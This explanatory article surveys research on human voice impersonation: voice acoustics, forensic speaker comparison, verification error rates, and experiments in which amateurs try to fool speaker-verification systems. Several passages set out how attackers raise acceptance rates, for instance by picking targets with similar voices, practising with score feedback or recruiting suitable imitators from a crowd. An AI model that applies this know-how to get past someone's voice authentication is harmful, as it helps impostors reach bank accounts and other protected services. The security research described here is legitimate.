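# How well people can imitate another person's voice, compared with machine voice cloning

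## What makes a voice recognisable, and how is an imitation judged?

Voice impersonation is a person's deliberate attempt to use their own voice to sound like a particular other person, the target speaker. Some researchers call it mimicry or imitation. Professional impersonators imitate known people for a living, while untrained impersonators have no training or professional experience. People also impersonate others to deceive. Machines can now imitate voices too. A voice clone is speech that a machine generates from recordings of a target speaker to sound like that speaker.

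The difference voice cloning makes depends partly on how well people could already imitate a voice without it. Phoneticians, psychologists and security researchers have measured this, but with such different methods that their results are hard to compare. Some played recordings to listeners, while others ran them through software that verifies a speaker's identity, and an impersonator can do well on one test and badly on the other. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of what a voice consists of.

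### Source, filter and habit

Speech scientists explain the voice with source-filter theory, which *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* (Fitch, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) reviews for humans and other animals. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two small pieces of tissue in the larynx, vibrate and collide. Each time they part, a puff of air escapes. The number of vibrations per second is the fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch. In adult speech, F0 mostly lies between about 80 and 300 hertz (Hz). The resulting buzz also contains energy at whole multiples of F0, called harmonics, so folds that vibrate at 100 Hz produce harmonics at 200, 300 and 400 Hz and so on.

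The buzz then passes through the vocal tract, the airway of the throat, mouth and nose. The air in the tract resonates at certain frequencies, the formants. Energy near a formant gets through and energy between formants mostly does not. Moving the tongue, lips or jaw shifts the formants, which is how a speaker turns one vowel into another. The length of the tract constrains the whole series. For a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the mouth, the *i*-th formant lies at

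$$F_i = \frac{(2i-1)\,c}{4L}$$

where *c* is the speed of sound in warm, humid air (about 350 metres per second) and *L* is the length of the tube. A tube of 17.5 cm, a little longer than the average man's vocal tract, has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. At 14 cm, close to the average for women, they rise to 625, 1,875 and 3,125 Hz. Real vocal tracts are not uniform tubes and their formants stray from these values, but a longer tract still means lower formants packed more closely together. Fitch and colleagues compare the effect to a cello and a violin playing the same note. An impersonator who matches only the target's pitch has the right note on the wrong instrument.

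The rest of a voice is largely habit: accent, choice of words, and prosody (the melody, rhythm, stress and tempo of speech). Identical twins give a rough idea of how much of a voice anatomy determines. *Euclidean Distances as measures of speaker similarity including identical twin pairs* compared acoustic measurements of the sound the vocal folds produce and the way the vocal tract filters it. By these measurements, twins were more alike than different speakers generally are, but less alike than two recordings of one person. Twins usually share an upbringing as well as anatomy, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. But if even twins' voices differ measurably, an impersonator who shares neither with the target has a larger difference to overcome.

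A person's voice also changes when they whisper, laugh, talk to a baby or have a cold. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which listeners sorted 30 short clips from a television series they had never watched, making one pile for each speaker they thought they heard. The clips came from two people, but listeners made between four and nine piles. Their usual mistake was to split one person's clips across several piles. Because the target's voice varies, an impersonator has some room for error. But listeners who barely know the target may reject even a genuine recording, so their rejection of an imitation is weak evidence that it was poor.

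### What a speaker can change

Pitch and tempo are the easiest features of a voice to alter. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, Skoog Waller and Eriksson (2016) asked 36 Swedish speakers to read a text in their natural voice and again as if they were 20 years older. The 24 speakers aged 40 and over also tried to sound 20 years younger. To sound younger, those 24 raised their average pitch (F0) from 156 to 166 Hz and sped up from 3.8 to 4.4 syllables per second. To sound older, they lowered their F0 to 145 Hz and slowed to 3.1 syllables per second. Sixty listeners then guessed the speakers' ages, and the guesses shifted in the intended direction by an average of 3 years. The listeners used tempo but not F0 to judge age, so changing F0 didn't help the speakers. Impersonators also risk changing features that listeners don't use.

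Formants are harder to imitate. A speaker can lengthen the vocal tract by lowering the larynx and shorten it by raising the larynx, but people differ greatly in how well they do this. Belyk, Waters and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in vocal size exaggeration*, altered recordings of speakers' own voices to suggest a larger or smaller body, then had the speakers imitate the altered versions inside an MRI scanner. The worst speakers showed almost no control, while the best matched the intended sizes nearly perfectly on average. Trained singers did better as a group than non-singers. The speakers mostly moved the first formant and, to a lesser extent, the second. Everybody gets practice in moving these two because they distinguish vowels. The third and fourth barely shifted, so an impersonator's own anatomy could plausibly show through in the higher formants.

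It is less clear whether men and women differ in this ability. Belyk and colleagues found that both changed their vocal tract length to a similar degree. But in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, men trying to sound larger shifted their formants considerably further than women did.

Voice quality, such as breathiness or creak, can also vary widely, although according to *Professional Mimicry* speakers control it mostly unconsciously. People can change their accent deliberately, and some are good at it. *Voice Disguise Strategies in Czech Male Speakers* (Růžičková and Skarnitzl, 2017) reviews a study in which eight Swedes imitated three regional accents, some of them with consistently authentic results. It also describes an experiment in which German listeners were better at identifying a French or American accent when a German was faking it than when the speaker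 was really French or American. The researchers suspected that the fakers used stereotyped pronunciations that listeners easily recognised. If so, an imitation can be convincing without being accurate, and acoustic distance from the target will sometimes be a poor predictor of what listeners believe.

### Voices as evidence

Much of the research on altered voices comes from forensic phonetics, the study of speech for the police and the courts. Its central task is speaker comparison, in which an expert compares a recording of an unknown voice, perhaps a ransom call, with a recording of a suspect. *From understanding to justifying* describes the expert's question as how much more likely the observed speech features are if the same person speaks in both recordings than if two different people from the relevant population do. Linguists usually answer by listening closely and measuring acoustic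 properties. The German federal criminal police office (BKA) also uses automatic speaker recognition, according to Wagner in *Examples of Casework in Forensic Speaker Comparison*. However, Klug, Jessen and colleagues report that only 10 to 20% of the BKA's comparison cases over 15 years met the requirements for automatic methods, which include having enough speech of adequate quality.

These comparisons can have serious consequences. *Comparing Voices* (Kvicalova and Bijsterveld, 2023) transcribes a seminar at which the phonetician Angelika Braun recalled a kidnapping. Police were following a suspect who had not been near the hostage for days, and they needed a voice report to get an arrest warrant. The suspect revealed the hostage's location under questioning. Investigators later told Braun that the report had most likely saved the hostage's life.

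If a witness heard the offender but there is no recording of the crime, police may hold a voice line-up, also called a voice parade, in which the witness hears the suspect among other speakers. Pautz, McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying unfamiliar voices*, tested the nine-voice version that official guidelines recommend in England and Wales. Their 271 participants heard about a minute of one side of a phone call, spent five minutes on a word puzzle, and then listened to the line-up. When the caller was in it, 38% picked the right voice and 55% picked a wrong one. When the caller was absent, 85% still picked somebody, even though the instructions had warned that the caller might not be there. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen the other voices for their similarity to the caller's, but real cases are hard in the same way. The results show that a stranger's voice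 may need little resemblance for a willing listener to accept it.

Deliberate change makes all of this harder. Forensic phoneticians mostly encounter it as disguise, where speakers try to hide their identity and do not care whom they sound like instead. How often disguise occurs depends on the crime. Růžičková and Skarnitzl cite German figures showing disguise in under 5% of all cases at Trier University between 1988 and 1995, but in 69% of blackmail cases. In a later count, 22.9% of 175 cases involved disguise, and Skoog Waller and Eriksson give 15 to 25% for the BKA's speaker identification section.

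Most voice disguises are crude. Růžičková and Skarnitzl asked 100 Czech men to disguise their voices as if they were criminals phoning their boss on a line that might be tapped. Forty-one raised their pitch and 29 lowered it, while 86 left their tempo alone. One of the researchers compared each disguised voice with the same man's natural voice and rated 53 of them easy to match and only 15 difficult. *A report on a voice disguise experiment* (Masthoff, 1996) describes similar results from 20 speakers, who altered at most two features and left the rest of the voice available for examination. In *Fundamental frequency measures in the comparison of habitual and disguised voices* (Matheus, Berejuk and colleagues, 2026), the mean F0 of 40 Brazilian speakers rose from 199 to 217 Hz when they disguised their voices, but their base F0, the vibration rate to which the vocal folds return after each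 rise or fall in melody, showed no reliable change.

Even a simple disguise can stop untrained listeners from recognising a speaker. In one experiment that Růžičková and Skarnitzl review, listeners identified 97% of familiar speakers when they spoke normally, but only 4% of the same speakers when they used falsetto. This does not show how well people can impersonate others, because a disguise only has to hide the speaker's own voice, while an impersonation also has to sound like a particular person. The legal risks differ too, since a good disguise helps a guilty speaker avoid a match, whereas a good impersonation could create a match with someone innocent.

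### How a machine compares two voices

Speaker verification software makes the comparison automatically. When a person claims an identity, for instance to a bank over the telephone, the software compares their voice with a stored sample and accepts or rejects the claim. Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) describe a typical design in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*.

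The real customer first supplies one or more recordings. The software reduces them to an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length that summarises the voice whatever the words were. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the software makes an embedding of the new recording in the same way and compares the two. The result is a similarity score, typically a log-likelihood ratio:

$$s = \log \frac{p(U_1, U_2 \mid \text{same speaker})}{p(U_1, U_2 \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

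Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two recordings, and the score expresses the forensic expert's question as a number. A score of 0 means the recordings are equally probable under both explanations. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means they are about ten times as probable if one person made both as if two people did. The odds that the caller is the customer also depend on how common impostors are, so they may not be 10 to 1. Instead of comparing probabilities, many newer systems measure the angle between the two embeddings. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) uses the cosine of this angle, called cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

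The last step is a threshold. The system accepts any score at or above it and rejects any score below, and it can go wrong in two ways:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong-speaker attempts accepted}}{\text{all wrong-speaker attempts}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts rejected}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

Suppose 1,000 wrong speakers and 1,000 genuine customers try a system with its threshold at 2.0. It accepts 10 of the wrong speakers, a false acceptance rate of 1%, and turns away 50 customers. The bank can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. All the numbers here are invented.

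| Threshold | Wrong speakers accepted | False acceptance rate | Customers rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| 2.0 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| 3.0 | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |

At a threshold of 1.5 the two rates are equal, so this system has an equal error rate (EER) of 3%. Researchers like the EER because it describes a system in one number and they don't have to pick a threshold. A false acceptance rate reported without its threshold tells readers much less, since the same software and voices can produce 0.2% or 3% depending on the threshold.

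Systems have become much more accurate. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the EER on a standard test built from YouTube recordings of celebrities fell from 8.8% with i-vectors, an older kind of embedding, to 0.8% with a neural network called ECAPA-TDNN. An impersonator's success against an early system is therefore weak evidence that they could fool a current one.

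Those error rates also assume that nobody is attempting an impersonation. The wrong speakers in standard tests use their normal voices, and their trials are called zero-effort attempts. Some of them get in anyway because they happen to resemble the customer, so any impersonation has to be measured against the zero-effort rate. If the 1,000 wrong speakers in the example tried again at a threshold of 2.0, this time impersonating the customer, and 25 got in, the false acceptance rate would be 2.5%. Since 1% got in with their normal voices, impersonation would have added only 1.5 percentage points. A paper that reported only the 2.5% would overstate the impersonators' skill.

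Scores can mislead in the other direction. An impersonator who raises their score from −6 to −2 has moved measurably closer to the target, but the system still rejects them. Showing that impersonation raised the similarity score is much easier than showing that it fooled the system.

Listeners need a different measure, because people lean towards one answer or the other. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, participants who judged pairs of recordings were biased towards answering "same speaker" when the voices were young or female. Psychologists separate that leaning from real discrimination with d-prime:

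$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

In a same-or-different test, the hit rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that a listener calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that the listener also calls "same". The function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, and d-prime is *z* of the hit rate minus *z* of the false alarm rate. A cautious listener with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d-prime of about 1.7, as does a more trusting listener with 92% hits and 39% false alarms. The trusting listener would accept nearly twice as many impostors, but both tell voices apart equally well. A d-prime of 0 means the listener does no better than chance. In the nine-voice line-ups, Pautz and colleagues estimated values of 0.8 to 1.3, depending on the length of each clip.

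### Three questions about one imitation

Judging an imitation can involve at least three questions: whether it sounds like the target, whether it sounds like a real person, and whether a machine accepts it. Researchers and journalists often answer one of these and let readers assume the answers to the others.

Whether an imitation sounds like its target depends on who is listening and what they are asked to do. According to *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, experimenters usually play pairs of unfamiliar voices and ask whether one person or two produced them. With familiar voices, they ask listeners to recognise or name the speaker. These abilities seem partly separate, since brain damage can impair one and spare the other. The target's sister may immediately detect an impersonation that convinces strangers who have heard one clip of the target.

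Human impersonators almost automatically pass a test of whether a voice is human. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) points out that they are living people who produce entirely natural speech. Their speech has none of the traces that loudspeakers or synthesis software can leave. It may still sound affected. Růžičková and Skarnitzl judged 59 of their 100 disguised voices unnatural, although people produced all of them. An experimenter who tries to detect machine speech by asking whether a voice sounds natural may therefore collect opinions about the speaker's acting instead.

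Speaker verification software can accept synthetic speech even when it sounds less natural than a person, because software that only compares speakers is not designed to detect artificial speech. Sahidullah and colleagues describe an experiment with around 300 speakers in which two verification systems accepted 81% and 86% of synthetic speech. The synthesiser predated the neural systems that they credit with sounding as natural as people.

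*BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), written for a competition in resisting fake speech, calculates two log-likelihood ratios for each recording. The first compares the likelihood that it is genuine speech by the target with the likelihood that it is spoofed speech that passes for the target, and the second replaces the spoofed speech with genuine speech by somebody else. A spoofing detector may catch a voice clone, but a human impersonator's speech is genuine speech by somebody else. Detecting an impersonator therefore depends on comparing the speakers, even though the impersonator is trying to reduce the difference that this comparison measures.

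## How close does an untrained person get after hearing a target voice briefly?

Vestman and colleagues asked six Finnish adults with no training in imitation, four men and two women aged 24 to 44, to sound like celebrities. They were modelling an attacker who uses freely available software to find a public figure with a similar voice, practises on that person's recordings and then tries to get past somebody else's verification system. Two of the men knew the study's purpose, and one of the six was a co-author of its preliminary version, *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?* (Kinnunen, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2018).

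### Six speakers and 36 celebrities

In the first session, each volunteer spoke normally for about six minutes. The researchers used software to turn this speech into a single embedding and compare it with the voices of 7,365 people in VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. For each volunteer, they picked the closest, median and furthest voices from the whole collection, and did the same for the 44 Finns in it. One man's closest match in the whole collection was the actor Jeremy Irons. Three of the four men had the same closest Finnish match, the actor and singer Samuli Edelmann.

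Each volunteer also had two "common" targets, chosen for their fame: a Finnish politician and either Hillary Clinton or Leonardo DiCaprio. That made eight targets per volunteer and 36 celebrities in all. Volunteers only imitated people of their own gender.

Five to six weeks later, the volunteers read out transcripts of short clips from their targets, with at least 30 seconds of speech for each target. For these "zero-effort" recordings, they used their normal voices and didn't know whose words they were reading. Two to six days later, they listened to the clips through headphones as often as they liked and imitated each sentence twice. The researchers kept the second try. Because the words were the same in both sessions, comparing the two scores shows roughly how much trying to imitate the target added.

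### What imitation did to the scores

The table shows the change in average similarity score, with 95% confidence intervals, when the volunteers switched from speaking normally to imitating. The first and third rows come from Vestman and colleagues, and the second comes from Kinnunen and colleagues. The three systems use different scales, so only the signs of the changes can be compared across rows.

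| Verification system | Closest | Median | Furthest | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attacked system | −5.2 ± 3.9 | +9.2 ± 3.3 | +6.1 ± 4.3 | −0.5 ± 3.8 |
| Second attacked system | −3.7 ± 5.5 | +15.0 ± 7.0 | +4.7 ± 7.4 | −4.0 ± 7.7 |
| Software that picked the targets | −9.7 ± 5.2 | +2.2 ± 4.3 | +5.9 ± 7.1 | −7.2 ± 4.3 |

Genuine recordings of a speaker scored about 50 on average on the main system attacked. A gain of 9 points is small by comparison, and the volunteers' average scores stayed far below the genuine ones whether they imitated or not. The researchers gave no false acceptance rate, but they say none of the six scored highly.

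Vestman and colleagues also write that the gains for median and furthest targets were not statistically significant, but their results for the main attacked system suggest that they were. The interval for the gain runs from 5.9 to 12.5 for median targets and from 1.8 to 10.4 for furthest targets, so neither includes zero. Perhaps they compared the separate intervals for the average scores of normal and imitated speech, which can overlap even when the difference between paired recordings is clear. In the preliminary version, they simply call imitation "helpful" for these targets. With only six speakers the intervals may be too narrow, but the most natural reading is that amateurs moved somewhat towards voices unlike their own, though not nearly enough.

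The difference in recording conditions probably did little to lower the volunteers' scores, at least for Finnish targets. The volunteers read aloud in a quiet laboratory, while the celebrities were mostly talking in interviews and other videos. The researchers compared the scores of mismatched pairs of VoxCeleb speakers with those of volunteers paired with VoxCeleb speakers. The two distributions overlapped almost perfectly for Finnish targets, but the volunteers scored slightly lower for the others.

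The task may also have been harder because the developers of the main attacked system had trained it on VoxCeleb2, which includes all the Finnish targets. The system had therefore probably learned to tell those celebrities from other people. A bank's software would not normally have been trained on its customers in this way. But imitation also did not succeed against the second attacked system, whose training data came from other collections.

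An independent experiment without verification software had a similar result. In *Voice disguise vs. Impersonation*, Delvaux, Caucheteux and colleagues asked 22 untrained French speakers to read a text at least five times while sounding as much as possible like a voice they had just heard. Each speaker imitated two targets of their own gender. The researchers then compared long-term average spectra, which show how much energy a voice has at each frequency over a reading. On their index of dissimilarity, two normal readings by the same person differed by about 2.2, while a person's normal and imitating readings differed by 3.3 to 3.5. The speakers had clearly changed their voices, but they had not moved closer to their targets. The distance to the first target was 4.3 in normal readings and 4.5 in imitations, and the distance to the second was 5.2 and 5.4. Neither increase was statistically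 significant.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Vestman experiment on current systems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review from August, still cite Delvaux and colleagues on impersonation by non-experts. Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Spectro-Temporal Modulation Representation Framework for Human-Imitated Speech Detection*, describe collections of real human imitation as small and scarce, and their own 100 clips involve professional artists. The main system attacked in the Vestman experiment had an equal error rate of 3.1% on a VoxCeleb test, and newer systems make far fewer errors on such tests. Newer systems would probably be harder for amateurs to fool, but this is a guess, because the speakers in those tests weren't trying to imitate anyone.

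### Why trying can make things worse

The drop for the closest targets looks odd at first, since these were the voices that should have needed the least work. Simple geometry explains much of it. Suppose each voice is a point in space and the target is a distance *d* away. The imitator changes their voice by an amount *c*, in a direction that is off from the straight line to the target by an angle *θ*. The new distance *d′* is given by

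$$d'^2 = d^2 + c^2 - 2cd\cos\theta$$

and the imitator ends up closer only if

$$\cos\theta > \frac{c}{2d}$$

If an imitator changes their voice by 2 units and the target is 10 units away, the change brings them closer as long as its direction is within 84 degrees of the right one. If the target is 2.5 units away, the direction has to be within 66 degrees. If the target is less than 1 unit away, a change of that size makes the match worse in any direction. Similarity scores are not exactly distances, but the same logic should roughly hold, so a clumsy imitation that improves a poor match can still make a close one worse.

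The preliminary version contains some evidence for this. Kinnunen and colleagues also scored the volunteers' speech against their own voices and found that it was less similar when they were imitating, and the closest targets were celebrities chosen because they sounded most like the volunteers.

Delvaux and colleagues' index behaves like a distance, so its averages can be used to estimate the direction in which speakers changed their voices. A rough calculation, allowing for ordinary variation between readings, puts the changes about 70 to 80 degrees off the line to the target, where 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated to it. The speakers seem to have picked up something about the target, but they changed so much else about their voices that they got no closer.

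Vestman and colleagues suggest another explanation for the results with famous targets, which is that people overact when they imitate somebody they know well. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The only clear drop for common targets was on the software that picked the other targets. On the main attacked system the change of −0.5 was indistinguishable from zero, and on the second system the interval easily includes zero. The researchers also chose the common targets by asking friends and colleagues to name the most famous people on a shortlist, which doesn't show how well each volunteer knew the voices.

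### What listeners made of it

An imitation that doesn't fool software might still fool people, who may listen for different things. To test this, Vestman and colleagues put together 625 pairs of recordings, using only the Finnish targets. They had 225 crowdworkers rate how similar the two speakers sounded on a four-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". Five people judged each pair, for a total of 3,125 judgements.

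On average, imitation did not make the volunteers sound more like their targets to listeners, though two of the men got higher ratings when they imitated. Listeners rated the closest targets as more similar to the volunteers than the furthest ones, so their ratings broadly matched the software's results on who sounded alike. In both the ratings and the software's results, the volunteers sounded a little less like themselves when they imitated.

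This was a hard test for the listeners. All were native or advanced English speakers, and none of the 40 who gave their mother tongue named Finnish, so most probably couldn't tell whether a volunteer had caught a target's accent or way of pronouncing a particular word. The genuine recordings also varied a lot. Listeners mostly rated clips of one Finnish politician as dissimilar to each other, because he was chatting on a talk show in one and giving a speech in another, so their low ratings of his imitators are weak evidence that the imitations were poor.

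The French experiment doesn't have the language problem, because its 23 listeners were native French speakers. They heard pairs of French sentences and had to say whether the same person had spoken both. They sometimes mistook an imitator and a target for the same person, but they did so almost as often when the imitator was speaking normally, since some people sound alike. More often, they mistook one person's normal and altered voices for two people. Untrained speakers can apparently disguise their own voices much more easily than they can imitate someone else's. None of the listeners knew the voices the way a target's family would.

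### Tempo moves more than timbre

Vestman and colleagues also measured what the volunteers had changed, and found the clearest change in tempo. When reading normally, the volunteers mostly spoke more slowly than their targets, as expected of people reading from a sheet of paper. After hearing the clips, they moved towards the target's speaking rate in most cases. One man was especially good at this, and he was also one of the two whose ratings from listeners improved, but one person isn't enough to show that matching the tempo convinced the listeners.

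Practice, rather than imitation, may explain some of the change in tempo. The volunteers had read every sentence several times before the researchers made the recordings they used, and people tend to read familiar text faster. Since most targets spoke faster than the volunteers, practice alone would have brought their tempo closer to the targets'.

The volunteers changed their pitch (F0) less. Three of the men barely changed it, while the fourth man and both women clearly changed theirs in some attempts. The researchers also aligned each imitation with the target's recording and averaged the differences in the first three formants. Imitation brought the formants closer to the target's in 14 of 24 volunteer-target pairs, usually by a small amount. If each pair had even odds of moving closer, 14 or more would do so about 27% of the time by chance, so this is very weak evidence of skill.

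The verification systems in the experiment used spectral features, which mostly reflect the shape of the vocal tract, so an amateur who perfectly matched a target's tempo could gain almost nothing. More recent software also seems to give tempo little weight. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used speaker verification embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range, not rhythm.

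Untrained people may still be able to change their pitch and formants. In *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012) asked 17 men and 15 women, all British students, to read in their normal voice and then to sound as masculine and as feminine as possible. The students relied on their own idea of how men and women sound, with no target voice to listen to. The table gives averages in hertz for single words. Formant spacing is the average gap between neighbouring formants.

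| | As masculine as possible | Normal | As feminine as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's F0 | 103 | 108 | 152 |
| Women's F0 | 186 | 202 | 257 |
| Men's formant spacing | 990 | 1,022 | 1,080 |
| Women's formant spacing | 1,131 | 1,182 | 1,195 |

Men who tried to sound feminine raised their F0 by 42% but widened their formant spacing by less than 6%. In the uniform-tube model, this corresponds to shortening the vocal tract from 17.1 to 16.2 cm. Cartei and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners needed a change of about 6% in formant spacing to notice it, so they think people would mostly hear the change in pitch. Lowering pitch was much harder because adults already speak near the bottom of their range, and the men managed a drop of only about 4%.

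Relative to the average difference between the sexes, though, formants were not always harder to change than pitch. Men trying to sound feminine covered 47% of the gap in F0 and 36% of the gap in formant spacing. Women trying to sound masculine covered 18% of the F0 gap and 32% of the formant gap. The usual advice that pitch is easy to change and formants are hard therefore fit only the men's results.

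The speakers tested by Belyk and colleagues barely changed their higher formants, but men in this study who tried to sound feminine raised their fourth formant by 7%, more than any of the others. The change in their first formant was not statistically significant. The two studies used different tasks, but it is too early to assume that an amateur's higher formants will always reveal the imitation.

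The Finnish volunteers probably changed their pitch and formants so little partly because they didn't need to go as far. Their targets were all of their own gender, and the average man and the average woman are much further apart in pitch than most pairs of men. Another reason is that imitating a particular person is harder than sounding "feminine", where almost any rise in pitch and formants goes in the right direction. The volunteers had to work out by ear alone which features differed from their own and by how much.

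People may also overlook some of the ways they could change their voice. When Cartei and colleagues showed their speakers a list of techniques, all 17 men and 14 of the 15 women said they had lowered their pitch to sound masculine. Thirteen men but only six women said they had lowered their Adam's apple, which lowers the formants.

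## What makes some amateurs better: talent, practice, feedback or the choice of target?

Averages over a handful of volunteers hide differences between them. For example, listeners rated the two Finnish men closer to their targets when they imitated. An amateur might do better than others because of talent, practice or feedback, or because they already sound like the target. Few experiments separate these explanations. The evidence is strongest for already sounding like the target, at least when the aim is to fool older voice verification systems. It is weakest for talent, which researchers have mostly studied with accents rather than individual voices.

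### Targets who already sound similar

Lau, Wagner and Tran (2004), in *Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Voice Mimicking*, asked two amateurs to imitate speakers from YOHO, a collection of recordings of 106 men and 32 women reading strings of numbers such as "36-45-89". The amateurs were a woman and a man whose first language was Chinese and who had lived in Australia for more than seven years. Each first recorded 40 phrases in their normal voice. The researchers used these recordings to choose three YOHO speakers of the same gender as targets: the one whose voice was closest to the amateur's, an intermediate one and the furthest. In each of four sessions per target, the amateurs repeated 40 of the target's phrases, each after hearing it once.

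At the equal error rate threshold, the system accepted up to 15% of the woman's attempts at her closest target and up to 35% of the man's attempts at his. At a stricter threshold that rejected all the ordinary wrong speakers in the collection, it accepted 5% of hers and 20% of his. Both amateurs failed against the intermediate and furthest targets. The man may have done better partly because he had 106 voices to resemble and the woman had only 32, but this is a guess because there was only one person of each gender.

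Lau and colleagues did not report how often the system accepted the amateurs' normal voices as their closest targets. They compared the imitations with attempts by wrong speakers in general, most of whom presumably sounded less like the target. Much of the 15% and 35% could therefore reflect natural resemblance rather than imitation.

Daniel Elenius's master's thesis from 2001 has the missing number. Elenius had untrained speakers and one professional impersonator practise imitating a target, first by listening and then also with the similarity score as feedback. Blomberg (2007), in *Speaker Recognition*, a lecture at the Swedish university KTH, gives the false acceptance rates:

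| Target | Before practice | After practice by listening | With score feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar voice | 18% | 48% | 57% |
| Voice of average similarity | 0% | 17% | No improvement |

Nearly one in five attempts at the similar target succeeded before any practice. Having a similar target raised the success rate by 18 percentage points before practice and 31 after it, while practice raised it by 17 points with the average target and 30 with the similar one. The two factors mattered about equally, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. This may be due to the threshold for success rather than greater skill at imitating similar voices. A modest gain takes many of a speaker's scores over the threshold if they start just below it, but may take none over if they start far below.

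These figures need some caution because Blomberg gives neither the threshold nor the number of speakers, and apparently pools the professional with the untrained speakers. Zetterholm, Elenius and Blomberg (2005), in *A case study of impersonation from a security systems point of view*, confirm that the rise after training was statistically significant. However, they describe the target as randomly chosen, which is hard to reconcile with Blomberg's account of one similar and one average voice.

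A follow-up with the YOHO recordings used six imitators, some of them professional linguists. Lau, Tran and Wagner (2005) concluded that the linguists could get past the system, and that other people had a good chance if they knew which speaker's voice was closest to their own. *Speaker Recognition Anti-spoofing* (Evans, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2014) reports that false acceptances rose from almost zero to between 10 and 60%, and that linguistic expertise helped only when the target sounded very different from the imitator. The study does not compare amateurs with professional impersonators, because linguists learn to analyse speech, not to perform other people's voices. Evans and colleagues also cite a contrary finding that professional imitators outdid ordinary people but still could not fool a verification system.

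How the researchers chose the targets may explain part of the amateurs' success. In the 2004 experiment, Lau and colleagues found the closest speakers with the same statistical models that the amateurs then had to fool. Every verification system scores some pairs of people as more alike than they really are. Picking the highest-scoring pair tends to select these errors, which then help an impostor who attacks the same system. Vestman and colleagues picked targets with one system and attacked others. They had far more voices to choose from, but concluded that untrained impersonators are not a high threat to speaker verification. The systems they attacked were also more modern, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the choice of targets.

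### Practice and feedback

Elenius's speakers could replay both the target's recordings and their own attempts. Because they got practice and feedback together, nobody can say how much of the 30-point rise came from each.

There is little evidence on whether repetition helps imitators who are not given a score. In the first YOHO experiment, the system accepted the woman most often in the fourth session, when she had heard the target's phrases four times. Lau and colleagues attribute this to practice, but it is one person's result. The French speakers tested by Delvaux and colleagues did not get any closer to their targets with repeated readings.

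It is also uncertain whether seeing a score helps. In Elenius's results, it added 9 points for the similar target and nothing for the average one. Zetterholm and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they used the same procedure with a professional impersonator, who said the digits 7 6 8 9 over a telephone line. They had picked the closest and the median voice for him from a database of enrolled speakers (22 men and women or men alone). He practised in three rounds with different feedback, and after each round he recorded the digits ten more times with no feedback. The table gives his average similarity scores.

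| Feedback during practice | Closest target | Median target |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal voice) | −4.96 | −6.96 |
| Playback of target and own voice | 0.18 | −3.26 |
| Score | −0.75 | −2.32 |
| Playback and score | −0.82 | −1.81 |

With the closest target, he did best after playback alone, for which he made only six practice recordings. With the median target, he improved in every round, but he had also had more practice by the rounds with a score. His best average was about 5.1 points above his normal voice for both targets, so he seems to have gained as much on the median target as on the closest one, but from a lower starting point. This fits the explanation that similar voices mainly give an impersonator a head start.

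Feedback could plausibly help with clumsy imitation, because a person who hears or sees that a change to their voice made the imitation worse can try something else. The Finnish volunteers, whose scores fell when they imitated their closest targets, had only the targets' clips to guide them.

The task was also much easier in Sweden. The professional had to say four words, and the verification system had a separate model of how each client pronounced each digit. Getting a few sounds right in a fixed phrase may raise the score on such a system. The Finnish volunteers had to imitate varied sentences, and the systems used there did not depend on particular words. Results for a practised string of digits probably overstate how well the same person could keep up an imitation in conversation.

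### Searching a crowd

Researchers can also look for amateurs who suit the targets they have, instead of finding a suitable target for a given amateur. In *Crowdsourcing Attacks on Biometric Systems*, Panjwani and Prakash (2014) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. From a pool of 176, they found six whose imitations a verification system accepted 44% of the time overall. Earlier experiments had reported lower rates for professional impersonators, but they used other systems and targets.

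The six were about one in 29 of the candidates, and Panjwani and Prakash say that good imitators are rare. We can infer little from their result about what the other 170 could do. If the system had accepted 1% of the others' attempts, a made-up figure, the average for all 176 candidates would have been about 2.5%, compared with 44% for the six.

The 44% also does not measure skill alone. Panjwani and Prakash were looking for good matches between candidates and a population of targets, so some of the six may have sounded like their targets to begin with. A group of amateur mimicry artists produced similar results, which suggests that experience of imitating people is not what matters most.

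Sahidullah and colleagues write that the impersonators raised their average score but did not exceed the target speakers' own. The false acceptance rate can still be high, because an impostor only has to reach the threshold.

The system used GMM-UBM, an already old design by 2014, which compares a speaker's typical sounds with those of a general population. As with the YOHO results, the 44% is a poor guide to what the same six people would achieve today.

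### Talent for accents and sounds

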